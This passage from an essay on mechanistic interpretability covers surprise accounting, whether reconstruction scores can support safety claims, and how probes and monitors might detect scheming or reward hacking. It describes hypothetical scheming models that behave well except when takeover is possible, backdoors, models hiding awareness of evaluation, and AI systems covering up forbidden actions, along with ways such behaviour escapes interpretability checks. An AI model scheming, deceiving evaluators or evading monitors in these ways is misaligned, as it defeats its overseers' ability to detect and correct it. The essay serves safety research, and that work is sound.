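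Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows. A full proof would have to describe the growth processes and rule out every poison that could stop them. He said current interpretability does terribly by this standard, although he thought it was doing decently at discovering meaningful structure. Retraining networks to suppress the noise might help, but the proof would then apply to the retrained network.

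### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, thinks strict proofs are unworkable for large networks. It proposes heuristic explanations, in which one assumes no further structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. A heuristic explanation of the model that finds the largest number gave estimates much closer to its true accuracy than the proofs did. But the explanation's conclusions are open to revision, so they are not guaranteed.

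ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures the quality of such explanations in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those coincidences. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but unlike those quantities, they have the same units and can be added.

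ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations, and the task is to explain why.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
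| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, which is 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so knowing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each TRUE to $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR instead of an AND adds 1 bit to the length of the explanation.

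The pattern of NOT gates covers 15 pairs of connections and adds 15 bits to the explanation. It makes the two halves of the circuit tend to give opposite values, which raises the chance that the output is TRUE to 78 per cent. The last pattern covers seven pairs of gates. Together, the patterns make one half the exact opposite of the other, so one half is always TRUE and the output is always TRUE as well.

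The third explanation improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, even though 15 of the 23 bits in the final explanation come from it. A researcher who judged each step by its immediate gain might have discarded it.

Under this method, if a network has simply memorised its answers, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation unless someone finds another explanation with a lower total surprise.

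### Objections to measuring length

All of these lengths depend on the choice of language. ARC counts 1 bit for the final OR because it assumes each gate could have been either an AND or an OR. If there were four equally likely kinds of gate, the final gate and each of the seven matched pairs would take 2 bits, and the total would rise from 23 to 31. Similarly, the SAE for GPT-2 is 3.8 times as compact as the raw activations at 7 bits per number, but only 2.5 times as compact at 4 bits.

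In theory, switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, whatever the data. This amount matters little for large datasets, but it could easily exceed the difference in length between two explanations of a small network.

A short explanation may also be impossible to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a zip file compresses a document but does not obviously help anyone understand it. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey therefore also require that people can understand each latent separately and combine what they learn, because an SAE has too many pairs of latents for anyone to study. But if the latents interact strongly inside the model, explaining them separately will miss part of the mechanism.

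A useful explanation can be larger than what it explains. An SAE's dictionary often has more parameters than the layer it describes, but only a few latents matter on each input. Gross argues that a compact proof should reduce the work of following the model's computation on all its inputs, even if it does not shorten the description of the model.

So far, most of the evidence comes from small models. Checking every input takes about a minute for a transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, but with 20 numbers it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. Gross did not expect proofs about large models in their current form to be more compact than running the models on the data and skipping a few near-duplicates. He thought compact proofs might be possible where the stakes were high enough to justify changing the model to suit them.

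## Whether a high score can support a claim about safety

People often quote reconstruction scores when arguing about whether a model could do something dangerous that its explanation leaves out. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued that an explanation of a large language model would have to cover about 99 per cent of its performance to help much with this question. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, doubted that it would need to cover so much. He has since given up hope that interpretability can guarantee that a model is not deceptive.

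### The argument for 99 per cent

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The abilities that would make a model dangerous are ones that weaker models lack. Greenblatt and Shlegeris were thinking mainly of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, and of superhuman models whose actions nobody can follow.

2. The gap between a weaker model and a stronger one is only one or two per cent of the loss. They estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that scored below 98 per cent would perform no better than GPT-3.5. Their baseline was a model that knows only how common each token is, or which tokens tend to follow each other. They called the figure a ballpark that needed checking.

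3. An explanation that scores 90 per cent may therefore cover only harmless things that the weaker model could do as well.

Suppose GPT-4 has a loss of 2 nats and predicting from token frequencies gives a loss of 7.5. Two per cent of the difference is 0.11 nats, so GPT-3.5 would have a loss of 2.11. An explanation that scored 90 per cent would have a loss of 2.55, much worse than GPT-3.5.

The same figures show why the threshold is close to 99. Let $g$ be the gap between the two models as a share of the total difference in loss, and $u$ the unexplained share. If the contributions of different abilities to the loss add up, then

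$$\text{share of the gap explained} \ge 1-\frac{u}{g}$$

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The table uses a gap of 2 per cent.

| Score | Loss left unexplained | Smallest share of the gap that the explanation could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.55 nats | 0 |
| 98 per cent | 0.11 nats | 0 |
| 99 per cent | 0.055 nats | 50 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.0055 nats | 95 per cent |

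If the gap were 1 per cent instead, a score of 99 per cent would guarantee nothing, so the right threshold depends on which two models people compare.

The table describes the worst case. If an explanation missed every ability in equal proportion, one with a score of 90 per cent would cover 90 per cent of the gap. Such an even spread seems unlikely, because SAEs tend to learn common features before rare ones, and the abilities that only a stronger model has probably matter on few tokens. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accepted that a 90 per cent explanation might happen to include a lot of what is specific to GPT-4, but argued that nobody could tell this from the score.

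Nanda asked whether they would prefer to measure the share of the difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-2 that an explanation recovers. They replied that this would only rescale the percentage and would not settle how high it has to be. With GPT-3.5 as the baseline, for example, an explanation with a loss of 2.05 nats would score 55 per cent instead of 99.1. The explanation is the same, but the lower figure gives a better idea of how much is missing. They preferred to convert the loss into training compute.

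### Nanda's replies

Nanda called the 98 per cent figure compelling but questioned what follows from it. An average gap of 0.11 nats could come from a slight improvement on every token, or from an improvement of 5.5 nats on one token in 50. He thought much of the difference relevant to safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. He recalled a similar finding from a paper on the "quantization model" of scaling, in which larger models predicted more tokens almost perfectly instead of doing slightly better on all of them. That paper studied models much smaller than GPT-3.5.

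If Nanda is right, an average over web text is even less informative, because an explanation could fail completely in the crucial places and still score 98 per cent. But researchers could test the explanation in those places, where large models do much better than small ones. Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed such a test. The researcher picks a task that small models cannot do, such as hard multiple-choice questions, and looks for a circuit in the large model. The circuit passes if it keeps 80 per cent of the large model's advantage over the small one when the researcher resample-ablates everything else.

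They also gave an example using APPS, a set of programming problems. They supposed that GPT-4 solves 50 per cent of the problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20 per cent. An explanation of GPT-4 good enough to solve 40 per cent would have to contain something that GPT-3.5 lacks, even though it would cover only two-thirds of the gap between the two models.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected such attempts to fail. They thought that solving a programming problem draws on so much of a model that reaching 40 per cent might be as hard as reaching 98 per cent on web text. Nanda was not very optimistic either, partly because he expected factual knowledge to be spread across many MLP layers. Both sides agreed that even a successful circuit would not be an explanation until someone works out what its parts do.

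Nanda also replied that an explanation can be useful without being complete. For example, knowing roughly why a model refuses a request might be enough to predict which harmless requests it will also refuse. Greenblatt and Shlegeris agreed that modest uses need far less than 99 per cent, but they wanted researchers to compare interpretability with simpler methods on the same task.

The two sides disagreed less about claims of safety. Enumerative safety is a proposal to list every feature in a model and confirm that none is deceptive. Nanda was pessimistic about it and thought it would need a score of something like 99.9 per cent. A participant added that there is probably no single threshold, since the evidence that a model is safe should grow with the share of its features that people have explained.

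Current methods fall short of either figure. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on the dialogue that sparse circuits do not reach 99 per cent even for one piece of a model's behaviour. Nanda said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if he came to believe it needed 99 per cent.

### A model that rarely misbehaves

Vojtech Kovarik, another AI safety researcher, has argued that even a score of 100 per cent would not be enough to show that a system is safe. He imagines a misaligned superintelligence that acts as a helpful assistant in every situation except those where it could take over the world. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" would account for all of its measured loss, but using the system would still be fatal. A score could rule this out only if it covered the inputs on which the system would behave differently. Nobody knows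 which inputs those are, so the explanation would have to account for all the loss on every possible input.

Failing to reconstruct a rare behaviour would hardly change the average loss, even if the behaviour appears in the test text. If it occurs on one token in a million, and the reconstruction's loss on that token is 10 nats higher than the original model's, the average loss rises by 0.00001 nats. On an 11-nat scale, that lowers loss recovered by less than 0.0001 percentage points. The behaviour would have to occur on about one token in 900 to lower the score by 0.1 percentage points.

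Such a small change would also be hard to detect in the average loss. Suppose the per-token change in loss from splicing in the explanation has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. On 10 million tokens, the standard error of the average is 0.00016 nats, 16 times the effect of the rare behaviour. Measuring the effect reliably would take about 10 billion tokens. A researcher would do better to read the tokens with the largest errors, where a 10-nat miss should stand out.

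A high score can support a claim that a behaviour is safe only if the test text contains that behaviour. If a behaviour occurs on average once in a million tokens, a sample of a million tokens has a 37 per cent chance of containing no examples, and a sample of 3 million has a 5 per cent chance. In Kovarik's case, the behaviour depends on a real opportunity to take over, so a test set of ordinary text would contain no examples at any length.

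Kovarik first wrote that the percentage of loss explained "isn't a good interpretability metric". After a discussion with other researchers, he revised this to say that the metric isn't enough to get guarantees, and agreed that it is a good way to track intellectual progress. The other researchers had pointed out that, for most tasks, explaining a high percentage of the loss in terms people can understand would be an impressive achievement. A description such as "It behaves like a helpful assistant" does not meet this standard, because it leaves out how the model produces its answers. For tasks such as sorting a list, where people already know an algorithm that performs well, they would also need a check such as causal scrubbing to see whether the model uses that algorithm.

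A stronger reply is that, in typical accounts of deceptive alignment, the model thinks about whether to deceive people on a fairly large share of inputs. If so, a human-understandable explanation of 99.9 per cent of the loss, confirmed by causal scrubbing, would probably have to include the mechanism for this reasoning. The researcher who made this argument conceded that the remaining 0.1 per cent could still be what matters, and that somebody might have inserted a backdoor by means other than ordinary training.

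The reply depends on whether the scheming affects the loss. Suppose a model checks on every input whether it could take over, and the answer is always no on the test texts. Replacing the check's result on one test text with its result on another would change nothing, so an explanation that left out the check could still score 100 per cent. The reply works better if the check relies on abilities the model also uses for ordinary tasks, such as planning or predicting what people will do. An explanation of those tasks would then cover the abilities, though not necessarily their other uses.

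Kovarik allowed one exception to his argument, for cases where the explanation replaces the system. A commenter on Nanda's later post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that people who understand 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part, leaving out whatever is hidden in the last 0.1 per cent. By the Chinchilla-style conversion, a model that started with a loss of 2 nats would still perform like one trained with roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the compute.

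Others in the thread doubted that this was practical. One replied that existing explanations cover more like 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of a model that they address. Another pointed out that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information nobody has understood, for instance in the exact strength of each latent or in latents whose meanings differ slightly from their labels. Running the reconstruction would then use that information too. A long list of rules that each make sense might also do something unexpected in combination.

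In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers explain how a model produces its normal behaviour, then watch for outputs produced by something outside that explanation. They do not have to explain dangerous behaviour in advance, because they only need to notice when the usual explanation no longer applies. The method could help with a behaviour that never appears in testing, provided the monitor is running when the behaviour occurs and does not raise too many false alarms.

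### Checking a random sample of circuits

If many of a scheming model's circuits would reveal its scheming, researchers could conclude that a model is probably not scheming if they examined a random sample of its circuits and found no sign of it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris mention this possibility, and say that its success would depend on how researchers sample the components and on what fraction of them would reveal the scheming.

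If a fraction $q$ of circuits are tell-tale and researchers recognise each one with probability $r$, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no recognised sign is

$$(1-qr)^n$$

If 1 per cent of circuits are tell-tale and are always recognised when examined, the chance of finding none among 300 circuits is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 per cent. The table shows how quickly this gets worse under less favourable assumptions.

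| Tell-tale share of circuits | Chance of recognising one | Chance that 300 circuits reveal nothing | Circuits needed to bring that chance down to 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 100 per cent | 5 per cent | 300 |
| 1 per cent | 50 per cent | 22 per cent | 600 |
| 1 per cent | 20 per cent | 55 per cent | 1,500 |
| 0.1 per cent | 100 per cent | 74 per cent | 3,000 |

Suppose someone initially thinks a model has a 10 per cent chance of being a schemer. If honest models always pass the inspection, a clean result lowers this to about 0.5 per cent in the first row but only to 2.4 per cent in the second. In Greenblatt and Shlegeris's terms, the first inspection changes the odds by a factor of 20 and the second by 4.5. They doubted that evidence from mechanistic interpretability would ever change the odds by more than a factor of 10, even if the field went well.

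The calculation does not depend on how much of the loss the 300 circuits explain. A random sample of circuits that explains a tiny share of the loss could be better evidence than a set that explains 90 per cent but was chosen because it was easiest to understand. But researchers rarely pick circuits at random, and they tend to publish the ones they managed to explain. If tell-tale circuits are harder to explain than others, however many circuits researchers explain, there could be no tell-tale ones among them.

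Researchers also have no agreed list of circuits to sample from. The share that would reveal a plan depends on how they divide up the model, and SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents. If 10 of the 16 million latents in OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 revealed a plan, researchers would have to inspect about 4.1 million at random for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 10.

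The chance of recognising a circuit that reveals scheming is also hard to measure, because researchers have no known examples of models that scheme without being deliberately trained to. They can train a model to scheme, but Greenblatt and Shlegeris saw a problem with any test of this kind. If the model's builders may use only simple training methods, its scheming might be much easier to find than scheming that arises naturally, but if they may use any method, they can design the model to defeat the specific tools being tested, which would make the test unfairly hard.

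Even inspecting every circuit might not be enough to show that a model is safe. Greenblatt and Shlegeris imagine a complete explanation in the form of a huge program whose variables are understandable and have roughly the expected effects when changed. Unless the program were very neatly organised, they would still be unsure whether its parts could combine to produce scheming in a way nobody had foreseen.

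### Finding a warning sign and ruling one out

One confirmed example can show that a model sometimes deceives people, but showing that it never does requires covering everything it might do. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as saying that interpretability may be able to "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". A tool that explains very little of a model can therefore still be valuable for finding problems.

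A participant in the 2023 dialogue argued that if a model is asked an innocuous question and neurons associated with murder and deception become active, that is informative even if most of the model remains unexplained. A comment on Nanda's post makes the same point using a model that writes a cake recipe while its activations represent advanced bioengineering. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's side replied that a probe would be more effective for this than reverse-engineering. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations, and it does not explain how the model works.

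Researchers have since found real warning signs with tools that only partly reconstruct a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated activations into text while auditing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The team confirmed these findings with independent methods, which mattered because training had rewarded the descriptions for reconstructing activations, not for being true.

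*Balancing rigor and utility* describes an earlier case in which researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. The model's score on a misalignment test rose from 0 to 8 per cent. The researchers did not need an account of the rest of the model to do this. The result shows that the original 0 per cent was unreliable, but 8 per cent may not be the true rate either, because subtracting the direction might have left some of the awareness in place or disturbed something else.

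Probes can also monitor models for known kinds of misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used a model's neurons as detectors without extra training. These generally recognised harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into models.

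Detectors of this kind still make mistakes. Suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of real cases of misconduct and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of other conversations. In a million conversations with 100 real cases, it would raise about 1,090 alarms, of which 90 would be real. That is a manageable number to check, and finding those 90 cases would be very useful. But the probe would miss the other 10, and it might miss every case of a new kind of misconduct that was absent from its training data.

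A warning sign also has to persuade people who did not find it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince many people. This favours using interpretability to find inputs that make a model misbehave. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought interpretability might do this extremely well if it succeeded. The misbehaviour would then be evidence even for people who did not trust the explanation that led to it.

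Claims that something is absent from a model are harder to check, as Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning shows. Unlearning is training intended to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge about cybersecurity. Developers judge it partly by whether the model does worse on questions about the subject. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who looked only at the lower test scores might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

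Many of the greatest hopes for interpretability depend on showing that something is absent from a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and learn what dangerous knowledge a model has. Developers can find one jailbreak without a complete account of the model, but to block them all they need some assurance that there are no others.

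One commenter on Nanda's post proposed an easier goal than proving the absence of deception. He expects each generation of AI models either to help make its successors more aligned or to deceive people about its own goals and pass those goals on. Developers would then only need to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, without listing every feature. The comparison would have to be fair across generations, because if newer models were better at hiding deception from the same tools, the measured level could fall while the true level rose.

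### What researchers and laboratories now aim for

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, writes that current research is unlikely to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, by interpretability or any other means. He uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He used to see interpretability as a realistic path to such safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He now thinks that people who held this view were right about the flaws of behavioural tests but overlooked equally serious flaws in interpretability, including the errors in its best tools.

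Nanda recommends a portfolio of imperfect defences instead. If a behavioural test misses 20 per cent of deceptive models and an interpretability tool misses 50 per cent, only 10 per cent pass both, provided the errors are independent. But if every deceptive model that passes the behavioural test also passes the interpretability check, adding the tool doesn't help. For this purpose, how much of the model a tool explains matters less than whether it catches problems that other methods miss.

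He is less confident about the distant future, when large numbers of AI researchers might inspect every latent in an SAE or find better methods. He does not feel able to predict what they would achieve.

In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda was optimistic about partial understanding. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised the hope as picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. If this means that a tool can detect nine concepts in ten, and detects each of those nine times out of ten, its chance of detecting a given concept would be 81 per cent in one attempt and 89 per cent in two independent attempts. More attempts could never raise the chance above 90 per cent, because the tool cannot detect the remaining concepts at all. Nanda also said that he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't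 deceptive, and that he didn't expect anything else to do so either.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe their team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems that matter for AI safety. They judge progress by results on tasks that researchers can test on today's models. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one of his influences was the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated. *Balancing rigor and utility* supports the change but raises the question of how researchers would notice that a test task had stopped reflecting the problem it stood for. Reconstruction scores have the same weakness, since they can rise without any gain in safety.

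Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models think at other levels of detail. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was working better.

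Two recent developments made the change more urgent. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people learn less from their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out what a model was thinking when it did this. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

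Some researchers think the field is giving up on full understanding too soon. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He believes people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In one kind of image model, ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100 per cent.

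If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons directly, without an SAE and its reconstruction error. That would remove one place where a dangerous mechanism could go unnoticed. But interpreting 99 per cent of neurons would not necessarily account for 99 per cent of the loss, and a neuron with a clear meaning can still take part in a computation that nobody has traced.
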